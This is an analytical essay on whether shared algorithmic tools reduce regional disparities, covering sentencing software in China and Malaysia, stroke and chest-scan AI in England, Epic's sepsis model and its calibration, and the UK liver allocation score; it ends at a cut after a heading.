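The best-known Chinese system is named after 6 February 2017, the day Shanghai's courts began the project. More than 400 officials from the courts, prosecutors' offices and police advised about 300 staff at the technology company iFlyTek. At first, the software mainly checked that the case file contained each required item of evidence. It now also finds similar cases, advises on detention and recommends sentences. It uses more than 50 variables, including the suspect's job history and whether the victim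 has forgiven the offence.

Wu and Lin, in *When Algorithms Meet Justice*, report results based on data from Shanghai's prosecutors. Cases handled with AI took 23% less time. Judges accepted 75.8% of the sentences that prosecutors recommended with AI support, compared with 65.6% of those recommended without it.

The two groups of cases may have differed from the start, because this was not an experiment. Prosecutors might have used the system more in simple cases, which are quicker and easier to agree on. In the invented figures below, the AI has no effect on what judges accept, yet both acceptance rates match the real ones exactly.

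| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases that are simple | 86% | 52% |
| Recommendations accepted in simple cases | 80% | 80% |
| Recommendations accepted in other cases | 50% | 50% |
| Recommendations accepted overall | 75.8% | 65.6% |

The real mix of cases may have been nothing like this, and the system may well have saved time. Comparing cases with similar charges, evidence and pleas would be more convincing, and random assignment would be better still.

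Even if the AI did raise acceptance, the sentences may not have become fairer. The 206 system gives recommendations to judges as well as prosecutors, and a judge who agrees with a prosecutor after seeing the same figure has not checked the sentence independently. If past sentences were too harsh, the judge and prosecutor would be agreeing on a sentence that is also too harsh.

Wu and Lin found signs of this problem in their fieldwork. Once prosecutors had seen the recommended sentence, they found it very hard to depart from it, even when the facts might have justified doing so, an effect called anchoring. American judges were similarly influenced by guideline figures that officials had miscalculated. Wu and Lin also worry that when a sentence is wrong, the prosecutor, the judge and the developer can blame one another.

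A predicted sentence can affect a case before it reaches a judge. About 87% of Chinese criminal cases now go through a procedure in which suspects admit guilt in return for leniency. Wu and Lin describe how a prosecutor might tell a suspect that the system predicts three to five years, then offer to recommend the lower end in exchange for a guilty plea. The suspect has no way to check whether the prediction is accurate.

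Defence lawyers have no access to the 206 system, cannot challenge its algorithms and often don't know that the prosecutor has used it. They have other software, such as Fa Xiaotao, which finds similar cases and calculates how often each side won. That could help a lawyer argue for a lower sentence, but it couldn't show that the 206 system had matched the client with the wrong cases. In Wisconsin, Eric Loomis couldn't examine how COMPAS worked either, but he knew his score and could dispute the facts behind it.

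### Shenzhen and the risk of new regional gaps

In 2024 the intermediate court in Shenzhen, a centre of China's technology industry, went further and built a system based on language models specialised in law. It now covers 85 procedures in civil, administrative and criminal cases, from filing and review to hearings and document drafting.

The court says its judges handled an average of 744 cases each in 2025, 249 (50%) more than in 2024 (Zheng, 2026, *AI helped Shenzhen judges handle cases 50% faster*). That is about three cases every working day. The average across Guangdong province was 483.

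Some of the rise may have had other causes, since courts across China concluded 8.9% more cases that year. The figure is also weak evidence about sentencing, because criminal cases make up only about 4% of the work of Chinese courts. And it measures only output, so it would be the same whether judges spent less time on each case because they had less to do or because they checked the drafts less carefully.

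By March 2026, 23 courts in 11 provinces were using the system, and the Shenzhen court says that dozens more cities will adopt it. In April the court published guidelines that forbid using AI to issue rulings or final decisions. AsiaNews' *In Shenzhen, AI improves court performance by 50 per cent* (2026) warns that the spread of AI could increase regional inequality. China has no uniform national standards for these systems, so each court must develop its own approach, and few places have as many people with the necessary technical and legal skills as Shenzhen.

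Differences in speed would probably appear first, with people in well-equipped cities getting judgments sooner, and differences in outcomes could follow. Guo and Yang (2025), in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in China's Criminal Justice System*, describe courts and prosecutors' offices across the country developing their own platforms. If each province trained its software on its own past sentences, judges within a province might sentence more alike, while the gaps between provinces stayed the same and were now backed by software recommendations.

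Courts could avoid this by sharing a system. Shenzhen's is built on a model from the Supreme People's Court that other courts could also use. But a shared system needs a source for what counts as a normal sentence, and Malaysia's experience shows that choosing one can be awkward.

### Malaysia's sentencing tool

Sabah and Sarawak, the two Malaysian states on the island of Borneo, began using an AI sentencing tool in February 2020. It covered only two offences, drug possession and rape, as The Star's *Sabah begins AI for data sentencing* (2020) reported. The judge used it only after a conviction and still decided the sentence. David Wong, then the chief judge of the two states, said, "I can assure you it will lead to consistency of sentencing," according to SoyaCincau (2020), a Malaysian technology site.

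Sarawak Information Systems, a company owned by the state government, trained the tool on cases from 2014 to 2019. It removed race as an input in response to concerns about bias. The version later used in the rest of the country still takes nationality, occupation and marital status as inputs, any of which could partly stand in for race. The Khazanah Research Institute, a Malaysian think tank, said steps like removing race were valuable but did not make the system perfect, and it considered five years of data somewhat limited.

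The institute also analysed cases from the two states and found that judges had followed the recommendation in only a third of them (Chandran, 2022, *As Malaysia tests AI court sentencing, some lawyers fear for justice*). Some judges gave shorter sentences because of mitigating factors, and others gave longer ones because they thought the recommendation was too weak a deterrent.

Hamid Ismail, a defence lawyer in Sabah, feared that young magistrates would accept the recommendation without question. "The AI acts like a senior judge," he told Chandran. He appealed after the magistrate in his client's case followed the recommendation. The institute's figure suggests that courts did not usually do so, at least early on. But a judge who departs from a recommendation may still be influenced by it, so the figure does not show that judges would have chosen the same sentence on their own in two-thirds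 of cases.

In one Malaysian case, the defendant, Denis, had 0.01 grams of methamphetamine. The tool recommended 10 months in prison, and the magistrate imposed 12 to send a message to other offenders. The High Court then reduced the sentence without explaining why. The Blavatnik School of Government's *Malaysia* (2026) counts the case as two departures from the recommendation. Both courts used their discretion, but neither the defendant nor the next magistrate can learn from the High Court's decision what was wrong with 12 months.

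In a later case from Sabah, the tool also recommended 10 months for a man with 0.07 grams of the same drug. The magistrate imposed that sentence, and the High Court upheld it in 2025. So a man with seven times as much of the drug initially got a shorter sentence than Denis. Their criminal records may explain the difference, and both quantities are tiny, but the tool was meant to make such comparisons unnecessary.

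From mid-2021, courts on the Malaysian peninsula also used a version of the tool. In Kuala Lumpur it covered 20 types of crime, and the Bar Council, which represents lawyers, complained that it had received no guidelines. The recommendations were based on patterns in past sentences in Sabah and Sarawak. If every judge followed them, sentences across Malaysia would become more alike because the rest of the country would be copying the sentencing habits of two states. In one assault case, the tool suggested a fine of 800 to 1,000 ringgit, but a Kuala Lumpur magistrate imposed 1,800.

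### Did sentences become more alike?

No known study from either country measures how much sentences for similar cases varied before and after the tools were introduced. Papagianneas and Junius wrote in 2023 that there was "no empirical proof" that Faxin's recommendations made outcomes more consistent. Wu and Lin say that the 206 system appears to make sentencing more consistent, but faster cases and higher acceptance rates cannot establish that. Wong's assurance about Malaysia was a prediction made as the tool was being introduced.

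Such a study looks feasible. In early 2020, Malaysia's tool covered two offences in two states, so researchers could compare the spread of drug sentences there with the spread on the peninsula, where courts had no tool until the following year. The pandemic began at about the same time, but it affected both regions. Chinese courts adopted their systems at different times and published almost 11 million judgments online in 2025 alone. Researchers would also need to read some of the unusual cases, as those in Houston did, because a court could eliminate the spread by giving every thief the average sentence.

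## Do shared AI tools narrow the differences between hospitals?

Stroke care in England is easier to study than sentencing in China or Malaysia because hospitals report their stroke patients to a national audit, the Sentinel Stroke National Audit Programme (SSNAP). Researchers can use the audit to compare treatment rates before and after a hospital adopts an AI tool.

In some strokes, a clot blocks a large artery in the brain. A specialist can often remove the clot through a thin tube passed up a blood vessel (thrombectomy), but only 24 centres in England do this. Nearly three-quarters of patients go first to their nearest stroke hospital, which usually has no specialist in reading brain scans. A doctor there has to notice the blockage, contact a centre and arrange an ambulance. Every delay makes the treatment less likely to help.

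Software can help with much of this. Within minutes of the scan, it marks a suspected blockage and estimates how much of the brain is already damaged, using the same cut-offs in every hospital and at all hours. It also lets the specialists at the centre see the images immediately, so a positive result can start the same transfer procedure everywhere.

Suppose doctors at a specialist centre recognise 95 of every 100 blockages, and doctors at a small hospital recognise 60. If both use software that catches four-fifths of the blockages their doctors miss, the figures rise to 99 and 92, and the gap falls from 35 to 7. If only the specialist centre buys the software, the gap grows to 39. Recognising a blockage achieves little, however, if the nearest centre is closed for the weekend. The King's Fund's *More than just hype* says that image-reading AI could improve speed and consistency, but assumes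 that the hospital already has the equipment and data the software needs.

### The English stroke-imaging study

Nagaratnam, Neuhaus and colleagues published the largest test of such software, *Artificial intelligence imaging decision support for acute stroke treatment in England*, in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. They used audit data on 452,952 stroke patients admitted to 107 hospitals from 2019 to 2023. Twenty-six of the hospitals, in four regional networks, introduced a product called Brainomix 360 Stroke as part of the study. Six of the 26 were specialist centres. The other 81 hospitals served as the comparison.

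| Share of stroke patients who had a thrombectomy | January 2019 to February 2020 | January 2022 to February 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| 26 study hospitals | 2.3% | 4.6% |
| 81 other hospitals | 1.6% | 2.6% |
| Gap, in percentage points | 0.7 | 2.0 |

The odds of a thrombectomy became about 2.05 times as high in the study hospitals and 1.65 times as high elsewhere. Dividing the first figure by the second gives the study's main result, an odds ratio of 1.24 (95% confidence interval 1.08 to 1.43). If the thrombectomy rate in the study hospitals had risen in proportion to the rate elsewhere, it would have reached about 3.7%. So the national trend does not account for roughly 0.9 of the 2.3 percentage points they gained.

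The software is one possible explanation, but the 26 hospitals were not chosen at random, and they treated more patients at the start. Hospitals that introduce new software also tend to retrain staff and reorganise transfers, and the researchers say they cannot separate the effects of these changes from those of the software.

Of the 81 comparison hospitals, five used AI stroke software at the end of the first period and 56 did by the end of the second, some of them the same product. NHS England's *‘Life-changing’ AI support helping stroke patients get a second chance* describes them as "hospitals not using the technology", which was wrong for most of them by 2023. The study compares a planned introduction across whole networks with piecemeal adoption elsewhere. This could make the software's effect look smaller than it was, since many of the comparison hospitals may have benefited from it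 too.

The researchers also compared patients within the 26 hospitals after the software arrived. Doctors used it for only 54% of them. Of the patients it was used for, 5.9% had a thrombectomy, compared with 3.4% of the rest. After adjustment for age, stroke severity and other recorded differences, the odds of a thrombectomy were 1.57 times as high with the software, or 1.29 times as high with a different method of adjustment.

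This comparison is weaker than it looks, because doctors in some hospitals may have had to send scans to the software by hand, and they had more reason to do so when they already suspected a large blockage. The figures for thrombolysis, which uses drugs to dissolve the clot, suggest that doctors did choose scans this way. Patients whose doctors used the software were about twice as likely to get these drugs as other patients (17.7% against 9.0%). Yet the overall thrombolysis rate in the same hospitals fell from 15.0% before the software was introduced to 13.2% afterwards. If the software had doubled a patient's chance of getting the drugs, the overall rate should have risen unless something else lowered it substantially.

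The same caution applies to the study's best-known figure. Patients who needed a transfer for thrombectomy left the first hospital after a median of 128 minutes if doctors had used the software, and 192 minutes if they had not. The 64-minute difference is between two groups of patients in the same period, so it doesn't show that transfers became 64 minutes faster than before. Some of the difference may also have another cause, since an obvious stroke might get both a quick scan reading and a quick ambulance. But the difference is large, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for stroke severity and arrival time.

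Four of the study's authors, including the corresponding author, work for Brainomix and have share options in it. Another author has share options, and three have consulting agreements with the company. The NHS funded the work, and an NHS-linked innovation body carried out the analysis with clinicians who, according to the paper, were independent of the company. NHS England also had reason to hope for a good result, since it had already introduced such software nationally by the time the study appeared.

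### Which gap narrowed?

The gap in thrombectomy rates between the two groups of hospitals nearly tripled. A patient's chance of having a thrombectomy depended more than before on whether the local hospital belonged to one of the four networks. A widening gap is a common risk when a health service introduces a useful tool in stages, especially if the first hospitals to get it are already ahead.

But the gap inside those networks may have narrowed. In hospitals that couldn't perform thrombectomies themselves, the odds of getting one were 2.34 times as high for patients whose doctors used the software. In the specialist centres, they were only 1.28 times as high. One would expect this pattern if the software mostly makes up for missing specialists. These figures have the same weakness as the other comparisons between patients, and Nagaratnam and colleagues do not report how much rates varied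 between hospitals before and after the software was introduced.

National figures on transfers point the same way. SSNAP's *Thrombectomy fact sheet* for 2024/25 counts 4,031 procedures, 62.5% of them on patients transferred from another hospital. Two years earlier, SSNAP recorded 2,825 procedures, 54.1% of them on transferred patients. Transferred patients account for about 1,000 of the 1,200 extra procedures. Hospitals without specialists were evidently sending many more people for treatment, but better ambulance arrangements or wider eligibility rules might explain the increase just as well as software.

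### After the national rollout

By the summer of 2024, every stroke centre in England had AI software. SSNAP's *State of the Nation Report 2025* (2025), which covers England, Wales and Northern Ireland, gives a thrombectomy rate of 4.4% for the year to March 2025, up from 3.9%, and reports slower growth than in earlier years. The number of procedures rose by 10%, compared with 30% the year before. This suggests that a lack of software was not the main thing holding back thrombectomy.

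At least 82 of the 107 English hospitals in the Lancet study already had such software by early 2023, so the rollout was a smaller change than it sounds. The national figures mostly show what happened when the last quarter or so of hospitals adopted it. We can't infer from them how England would have done without AI.

Large regional differences remain. In the year to March 2026, 4.7% of stroke patients had a thrombectomy, but the rate ranged from 1.9% to 9.7% depending on where the patient lived, according to SSNAP's *Atlas of Variation Report 2026* (2026). These rates are not adjusted for differences between patients, and some areas may have more people with the kind of stroke that thrombectomy can treat, but this is unlikely to explain the whole fivefold gap.

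It is unclear whether the range was wider before the rollout. The Stroke Association (2023), a charity, reported a national rate of 3.3% and "hugely" different rates in London and in regions such as the East and North East. An undated PoliticsHome article, *Saving Brains*, says that 80% of patients who needed a thrombectomy got one in London, against 0–30% in other parts of England. The audit gives shares of all stroke patients, so its figures can't be compared directly with these. HQIP, which commissions the audit, still lists unwarranted variation between services among the problems in *Stroke care* (2026), its summary of the newest results.

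Much of the remaining difference between hospitals has little to do with reading scans. Rowe (2026) reports in *Thousands of stroke patients denied life-changing treatment, charity warns* that only 17 of the 24 English centres perform thrombectomies at all hours. NHS England replied that more than eight in ten people now have access to a centre that does. NR Times' *Life-saving stroke therapy still not available 24/7 across England* identifies Yorkshire and the north-east as the areas without a 24-hour service, and attributes this to shortages of stroke doctors, specialist nurses and the radiologists who remove the clots.

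Rowe describes Phil Woodford, an NHS director from Preston who had a stroke one weekend in 2016, before his nearest service opened at weekends. He was left with permanent pain and reduced movement on his left side, and retired early. Even with a perfect reading of his scan, no one would have been available to operate. In such places, better detection could make the inequality more visible without reducing it, because doctors would identify more patients whom they could not get treated in time.

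### One fund, sixty-six trusts

In 2023 NHS England launched the AI Diagnostic Fund, which gave £21 million to help 66 of England's 124 acute hospital trusts use AI to read chest scans, mainly to find lung cancer sooner. The trusts belonged to 12 regional imaging networks, each of which chose a tool for its members. In *Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics*, Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues studied ten of the networks through interviews, meetings and documents.

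The programme's leaders expected contracts by November 2023 and the first use on patients a month later. In the three networks that the researchers followed most closely, contracts came in March, May and September 2024. The tools were working in 24 of the 66 trusts by November 2024 and in 43 by June 2025. Two years after the launch, about a third of the trusts in the programme still lacked a working tool. Another 58 trusts had never been part of the programme, although some may have bought their own software.

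Much of the delay came from work that each trust had to repeat. Trusts store and display scans on different IT systems, so engineers often had to connect the software separately at each one. Trusts also had their own safety and data protection forms, and many could not or would not accept another trust's paperwork. The networks could choose a supplier but had no authority to sign contracts for their members. Dedicated project managers helped considerably, but in trusts without one, clinical staff did the work on top of their usual jobs during a busy winter.

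One network had already given its trusts a common IT system, so it could set up the software once for all of them. Another used the programme to begin introducing a common system and fell behind as a result. Meeting the timetable is therefore a poor measure of success, because the second network may end up with more consistent services than one that quickly connected its tool to several incompatible systems.

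The tools and how they were used varied between trusts. Nine of the ten networks chose software for X-rays and one chose software for CT scans. Most wanted it to move urgent cases up the queue. Some used it for scans that family doctors had requested, others for hospital or emergency patients too. One network limited it to people over 40, while three had no age limit. In one network only radiologists could see the results, and in another all clinical staff could.

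A 35-year-old with an early tumour might get an AI reading in one network and not in the next because local committees decided differently. Some of those decisions may suit local needs. But some committee members told the researchers that they did not know enough to judge between the suppliers, and others said that scoring bids on equality felt like "box-ticking".

Ramsay and colleagues could not study whether patients benefited, because the tools arrived too late. Many networks also struggled to supply the before-and-after figures NHS England wanted. Tools are probably hardest to install, and their effects hardest to measure, in trusts with poor data systems, so early evaluations may come disproportionately from the trusts that needed help least.

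### Scores for surgical waiting lists

Surgeons at some English trusts use a score to help them decide who should have surgery first. The company C2-Ai sells a system that gives each person on the waiting list a priority score from 4 to 100, based on their risk of dying or suffering complications, how their condition may worsen while they wait, and other factors such as pain and social circumstances.

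National Health Executive's *Hospitals prioritise patients most in need of surgery and increase capacity* reports results from three trusts in Cheshire and Merseyside, where the system covered 125,000 patients. Emergency admissions from the waiting list fell by more than 8%, and the number of people waiting over a year fell by 27.1% in six weeks. Surgeons spent 30% less time sorting patients.

The article treats these as effects of the system but gives no comparison group and cites no published study. The fall in long waits is especially hard to credit to a score, because a score adds no operations. It only reorders the queue, so treating a high-risk patient sooner makes someone else wait longer. The article does say that independent hospitals, which had been rejecting 60% of the patients the NHS sent them, began to accept nearly all of them, and this could have added operations. The score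 may have helped by identifying suitable patients. The trusts may also have been recovering from the pandemic at the time, as hospitals without the score were.

A fair test would introduce the score in some trusts before others, in random order, and compare emergency admissions and deaths. It should also track the people at the bottom of the list, because the supplier's figures do not cover their waits.

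Even an accurate score would not give patients in different places the same wait. Suppose two trusts both score a woman with gallstones at 60. One has enough surgeons to treat everyone above 50 within four months, but the other can treat only those above 70 in that time. New Zealand began using points systems for planned surgery in the 1990s. In 2011 its Auditor-General reported that health boards used different scoring tools and different thresholds, so people with similar needs did not have equal access to treatment. A shared score would still make such gaps easier to see, which might put pressure on a government to properly fund the trust with too few surgeons.

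### When identical software performs differently

The most closely examined example is an American tool for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection that doctors need to treat quickly. Epic, which supplies the record system in a large share of American hospitals, built the tool using data from about 405,000 patient visits at three health systems. The tool updates each patient's risk score every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it.

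In 2021 Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested Epic's sepsis score on 38,455 hospital stays and published the results in *JAMA Internal Medicine*. They measured the chance that a random patient with sepsis would score higher than a random patient without it. Guessing would give 0.5 and perfect ranking would give 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the figure at Michigan was 0.63. At the alert level the hospital used, the tool flagged 18% of stays but missed two-thirds of sepsis cases. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

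Patrick Lyons and colleagues found in 2023 that the tool's performance varied among nine hospitals in a single American network, from about 0.55 to 0.73. The hospitals had the same owner and used the same software, but a patient's protection still depended on which one they were in. The tool tended to do worse where patients had more sepsis, cancer and other illnesses.

Part of the problem was that a doctor's order for antibiotics could raise the first version's score, even though a doctor who orders antibiotics often already suspects an infection. In 2024 other Michigan researchers, led by Fahad Kamran, counted only the scores from before doctors had ordered a blood test for infection, and found that the tool did little better than chance.

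This affects differences between hospitals as well as accuracy. A score that rises when doctors act will rise early where doctors are quick to suspect sepsis and late where they are slow. The tool would then repeat the differences in practice it was supposed to reduce, and give the least help to the slower hospital, which needs it most.

Epic released a new version of its sepsis model in 2022. According to the medical news site STAT, the company adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis begins, made the score depend less on antibiotic orders, and advised hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it. Local training should make the predictions more accurate, but it also means that two hospitals using the model may have different formulas. A patient who moves between them could therefore be rated low risk at one and high risk at the other without getting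 any sicker.

### Adjusting a tool to local patients

A less drastic remedy is calibration, which corrects the percentages without changing the ranking of patients. A tool is well calibrated if, for example, about 20% of the patients it gives a 20% risk turn out to have the condition. Suppose a tool flags 60% of patients with sepsis and 10% of patients without it at every hospital, and sepsis is five times as common at Hospital A, where the developers built the tool, as at Hospital B.

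| | Hospital A | Hospital B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Patients with sepsis | 100 | 20 |
| Flagged, with sepsis | 60 | 12 |
| Flagged, without sepsis | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 40% | 11% |

An alert that means a 40% risk at A means an 11% risk at B, where nurses will soon learn to ignore it. Hospital B can correct the figure by working in odds, the number of patients with sepsis for each patient without it:

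corrected odds = tool's odds × (odds of sepsis at B ÷ odds of sepsis at A)

The tool's risk of 40% is equivalent to odds of 40 to 60, or 0.67. The odds of sepsis are 2 to 98 (0.0204) at B and 10 to 90 (0.111) at A. The corrected odds are therefore 0.67 × (0.0204 ÷ 0.111), or about 0.12, which is a risk of 11%.

The two hospitals must then decide what to keep the same. If both use the tool's original cut-off, identical test results produce the same alert decision at both, but most alerts at B are wasted. If both alert staff only when the corrected risk passes 20%, an alert is worth acting on at either hospital, but some patients who would trigger one at A will not trigger one at B. Both policies are consistent, so a regulator who required only "the same tool everywhere" would leave that choice open.

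Calibration can't fix a tool that ranks patients badly, as Epic's tool did at Michigan, because raising or lowering everyone's percentage would leave the same patients at the top of the list.

When it compares hospitals, the English stroke audit (SSNAP) now uses machine learning to set each one its own target for thrombolysis, so that a hospital isn't blamed for having fewer patients who could benefit. The method came from a research project that also showed hospitals where their practice differed from others'. NIHR's *SAMueL 2*, the project's own account, says that thrombolysis rose from 9.7% to 14.5% in six hospitals that received support. There was no comparison group, and the hospitals also had money for improvements. But this use of an algorithm starts by identifying the differences between hospitals, whereas with software that reads scans, hospitals can only hope that the differences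 will shrink.

### What earlier protocols achieved

Hospitals were trying to standardise care long before AI, with written guidelines and computer reminders. In 2004 Jeremy Grimshaw and colleagues reviewed 235 studies of ways to get doctors to follow guidelines. Reminders typically increased the share of patients who got the recommended care by about 14 percentage points, and sending out the guideline increased it by about 8. In 2020 Janice Kwan and colleagues reviewed 122 trials of computerised decision support in the *BMJ* and found an average gain of 5.8 points, though results varied widely between trials. These improvements are useful, but like the Kentucky bail estimates they are averages, so they don't show whether gaps between hospitals narrowed.

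Computers can make care very consistent when staff agree to follow them closely. In 1999, Thomas East and colleagues published a randomised trial of 200 patients with severe lung failure at ten American centres. For one of the two groups, staff received instructions from a computer program on how to adjust the ventilators, and they followed about 94% of them. Patients in this group had less lung damage from over-inflation than the other group, but were not significantly more likely to survive.

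Hospitals had a sepsis protocol long before Epic's score. In 2001 a trial at one Detroit hospital found that a strict six-hour sequence of measurements and treatments cut deaths from 46.5% to 30.5%, and hospitals around the world adopted it. Later trials in many hospitals did not reproduce the result. In 56 English hospitals, 29.5% of patients treated under the protocol died within 90 days, compared with 29.2% of those treated as their doctors thought best. By then doctors were giving antibiotics and fluids earlier as part of ordinary care, so they may already have been using the parts of the protocol that worked.

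A protocol can also standardise a mistake. After a Belgian trial in 2001, many intensive care units began using insulin to keep patients' blood sugar within a narrow, low range. NICE-SUGAR, a much larger international trial, compared this target with a looser one in 6,104 patients, using a computer program to guide insulin doses in both groups. The results, published in 2009, showed that 27.5% of patients died under the tight target and 24.9% under the looser one. On those figures, units that had been slow to adopt the tight target had been giving safer care.

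## What happens when one formula decides for a whole country?

If every intensive care unit had been required to adopt the tight blood sugar target, all their patients would have been exposed to the mistake. Since 20 March 2018, the United Kingdom has required a single formula to be used to rank adults across the country for livers from many deceased donors.

### From zones to a national list

Seven British hospitals, called centres, transplant livers. Before 2018, each centre had a geographic zone and normally received the livers from donors who died there. Its clinicians then chose the patient by estimated need, according to Allen, Taylor and colleagues in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*. A patient's chances therefore depended partly on how many donors died nearby and how many very sick people were on the same centre's list.

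In November 2013, NHS Blood and Transplant, the public body that runs organ donation, set up a working group to find a better way to allocate livers from deceased donors. The group had to find the system with the fewest deaths on the waiting list and the longest survival from the day a patient joined it. It reported a year later, but the new system did not start until March 2018, according to the current rulebook, NHS Blood and Transplant's *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025).

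The British Liver Trust, a patients' charity, describes the three aims under consideration. A system based on need gives the liver to the sickest person, who may not live long afterwards. One based on utility gives it to the person likely to live longest with it, who may have been able to wait. The working group chose the third aim, benefit, which is the extra life that the transplant adds. Most other countries' systems use need.

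### How the score works

The National Liver Offering Scheme covers livers from donors whose brains have stopped working while machines keep their hearts beating. The most urgent patients, such as those whose livers have suddenly failed, come first. If none of them takes the liver, a computer makes a random draw. One time in ten, it offers the liver to people with certain less common liver problems, in order of waiting time. Otherwise it offers the liver to adults on the main list, who have chronic liver disease or the most common type of liver cancer.

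On the main list, the computer leaves out anyone who has the wrong blood group or whose weight differs from the donor's by more than 20 kg. It then calculates a Transplant Benefit Score for everyone else, using 16 facts about the patient and 6 about the donor. The facts about the patient include age, the type of liver disease, blood test results and the size of any tumours. The patient with the highest score gets the first offer.

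The score comes from two statistical models, M1 and M2, described in NHS Blood and Transplant's 2021 technical paper *National Liver Offering Scheme*. M1 estimates how long the patient would survive on the waiting list, and M2 estimates how long the patient would survive with this particular liver. Both estimates cover only five years.

score = expected days alive with this liver (M2) − expected days alive without it (M1)

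Suppose Ruth is 62 and Tom is 30. The models estimate the average share of patients like them who would be alive during each of the next five years.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Year 4 | Year 5 | Total in years | Total in days |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth with the liver | 93% | 90% | 88% | 86% | 83% | 4.40 | 1,606 |
| Ruth without it | 60% | 15% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0.80 | 292 |
| Tom with the liver | 95% | 92% | 90% | 88% | 86% | 4.51 | 1,646 |
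| Tom without it | 85% | 65% | 45% | 30% | 20% | 2.45 | 894 |

Ruth's score is 1,606 − 292 = 1,314 and Tom's is 1,646 − 894 = 752, so Ruth gets the offer.

The five-year limit can change who ranks higher. Suppose that with a transplant Ruth could expect to live 12 years and Tom 35, and that Tom would live about 3 years without one. Over a whole lifetime, the transplant would give Ruth about 11 extra years and Tom about 32, and the ranking would reverse. But nobody can score more than five years' worth of days, so the decades a young patient could gain beyond that are not counted.

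The limit also means that M2 gives nearly everyone a similar figure, because most people who get a new liver survive most of the next five years. Patients' rankings therefore depend mainly on M1, which predicts how soon they would die without a transplant. The scheme aims to rank patients by benefit, but in practice its ranking is closer to one based on need, as M1 estimates it.

M1 is also the harder model to build, because most patients on a waiting list leave it by getting a transplant. When clinicians gave livers to the sickest patients, the data no longer showed what would have happened to them without a transplant, so waiting looked safer than it was. The statisticians corrected for this by giving more weight to the patients who stayed on the list. For example, if three of four similar patients got transplants, the fourth would count as four people. The correction depends on having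 recorded everything that made clinicians pick the other three. It also can't make up for the lack of data on later years, as few patients wait more than two years.

The scheme started with models built from patients who joined the list between 2006 and 2012. M1 took account of the year a patient joined, but put everyone who joined after 2012 in the earliest year available. Someone without cancer who joined in 2019 was therefore scored as though they had joined in 2006. The computer calculated each score to five decimal places of a day, or less than a second, but NHS Blood and Transplant's own analysts later found that the choice of year made a large difference to predicted survival.

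### What improved

Allen and colleagues, some of whom designed and monitor the scheme, report that waiting-list deaths fell significantly in its first two years and that patients survived longer after joining the list. Newer figures come from NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, dated October 2025. The table covers adults on the routine list, grouped by when they joined it, with years running from March to March.

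| Joined the list | Transplant within a year | Died or became too ill within a year | Died or became too ill within two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014/15 | 65% | 11% | 14% |
| 2015/16 | 67% | 10% | 12% |
| 2016/17 | 71% | 11% | |
| 2018/19 | 74% | 6% | 9% |
| 2019/20 | 70% | 8% | 9% |
| 2020/21 | 61% | 12% | 14% |
| 2021/22 | 59% | 9% | 11% |
| 2022/23 | 60% | 9% | 12% |
| 2023/24 | 61% | 8% | 13% (first half of the year) |

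In the first year of the scheme, the share of patients who died or became too ill for a transplant within a year nearly halved. Some of this may reflect a good supply of livers, since the transplant rate was already rising before 2018. The recent figures are in some ways more impressive, because slightly fewer patients die or become too ill within a year than before the scheme, even though fewer get a transplant in that time (only about 60%). We would expect this if livers were going to the people in most immediate danger.

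Over two years, though, the advantage has largely disappeared. Of the patients who joined in 2022/23, 12% had died or become too ill within two years, compared with 12–14% before the scheme. The formula may now mostly postpone deaths on the list, or it may be preventing a rise that the shortage of livers would otherwise have caused. A before-and-after comparison cannot show which is happening, and the pandemic complicates it further. Survival in the first year after a transplant has not changed significantly.

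The scheme was also meant to make geography matter less. According to the review, the division of transplants among the seven centres has changed significantly, and so has the number of livers that stay in their own zone. But a change in the centres' shares doesn't show that equally ill patients in Leeds and London now have the same chance of a transplant.

### Who waits longer

The review's charts also give transplant rates by age for each quarter. Averaging them over three periods gives these approximate shares of patients who got a transplant within a year of joining the list:

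| Age | Joined 2014–17 | Joined 2018–20 | Joined 2022–24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25–39 | 62% | 64% | 51% |
| 40–49 | 69% | 57% | 49% |
| 50–59 | 68% | 72% | 62% |
| 60 and over | 69% | 80% | 71% |

Before the scheme, people in their forties and people over 60 had the same chance of getting a liver transplant within a year. In the scheme's first two years, the chance was 23 percentage points higher for the older group. Since then, there have been fewer livers per patient, and almost all of the drop in the chance of a transplant compared with 2014–17 has been among people under 60.

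Some of the age difference may be justified. An older person with the same blood test results may well die sooner, and death rates on the list became more equal across age groups after 2018. A defender of the scheme could say that clinicians used to let too many older patients die, and that the formula corrected this.

But the adjustment is large. In a modelling exercise, researchers applied the score to 1,808 people whom Edinburgh's transplant unit had assessed. Patients aged 60 or over and those aged 25–49 were equally ill on the standard British measure of liver disease. The formula predicted that without a transplant the typical older patient would live 263 days and the typical younger one 861. With a transplant, the predictions were almost the same, at 1,599 and 1,573 days. The older group's median score was nearly twice as high, 1,317 against 706, and almost all of the difference came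 from the predictions of survival without a transplant.

Some of the older patients could reach a score that made an organ offer likely while they were still too well to qualify for the list, whereas many younger ones had to become extremely ill first. The formulas used in the United States and by Eurotransplant, which allocates organs in several European countries, did not favour either age group.

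People with primary sclerosing cholangitis (PSC), a disease that scars the bile ducts, are particularly exposed to this because they are typically diagnosed in their twenties or thirties. *NLOS*, a response by the patients' charity PSC Support to a draft review of the scheme in September 2025, says that patients describe their time on the list as "years lost". The score counts days alive but not their quality, so being too ill to work or look after a child gives a patient no extra priority unless the illness also brings death closer.

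Liver cancer patients were an early concern too, because the committee that monitors the scheme noticed that few of them were getting offers by name. In November 2019 NHS Blood and Transplant's liver advisers agreed to set up a group to look at updating the models. Yet on average across the review's quarterly figures, about 74% of cancer patients got a transplant within a year, both before the scheme and in its first two years. The average was about 67% for those who joined in 2022–24, a smaller fall than for people in their forties. Centres were probably giving cancer patients livers that the formula does not control.

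### What the formula does not decide

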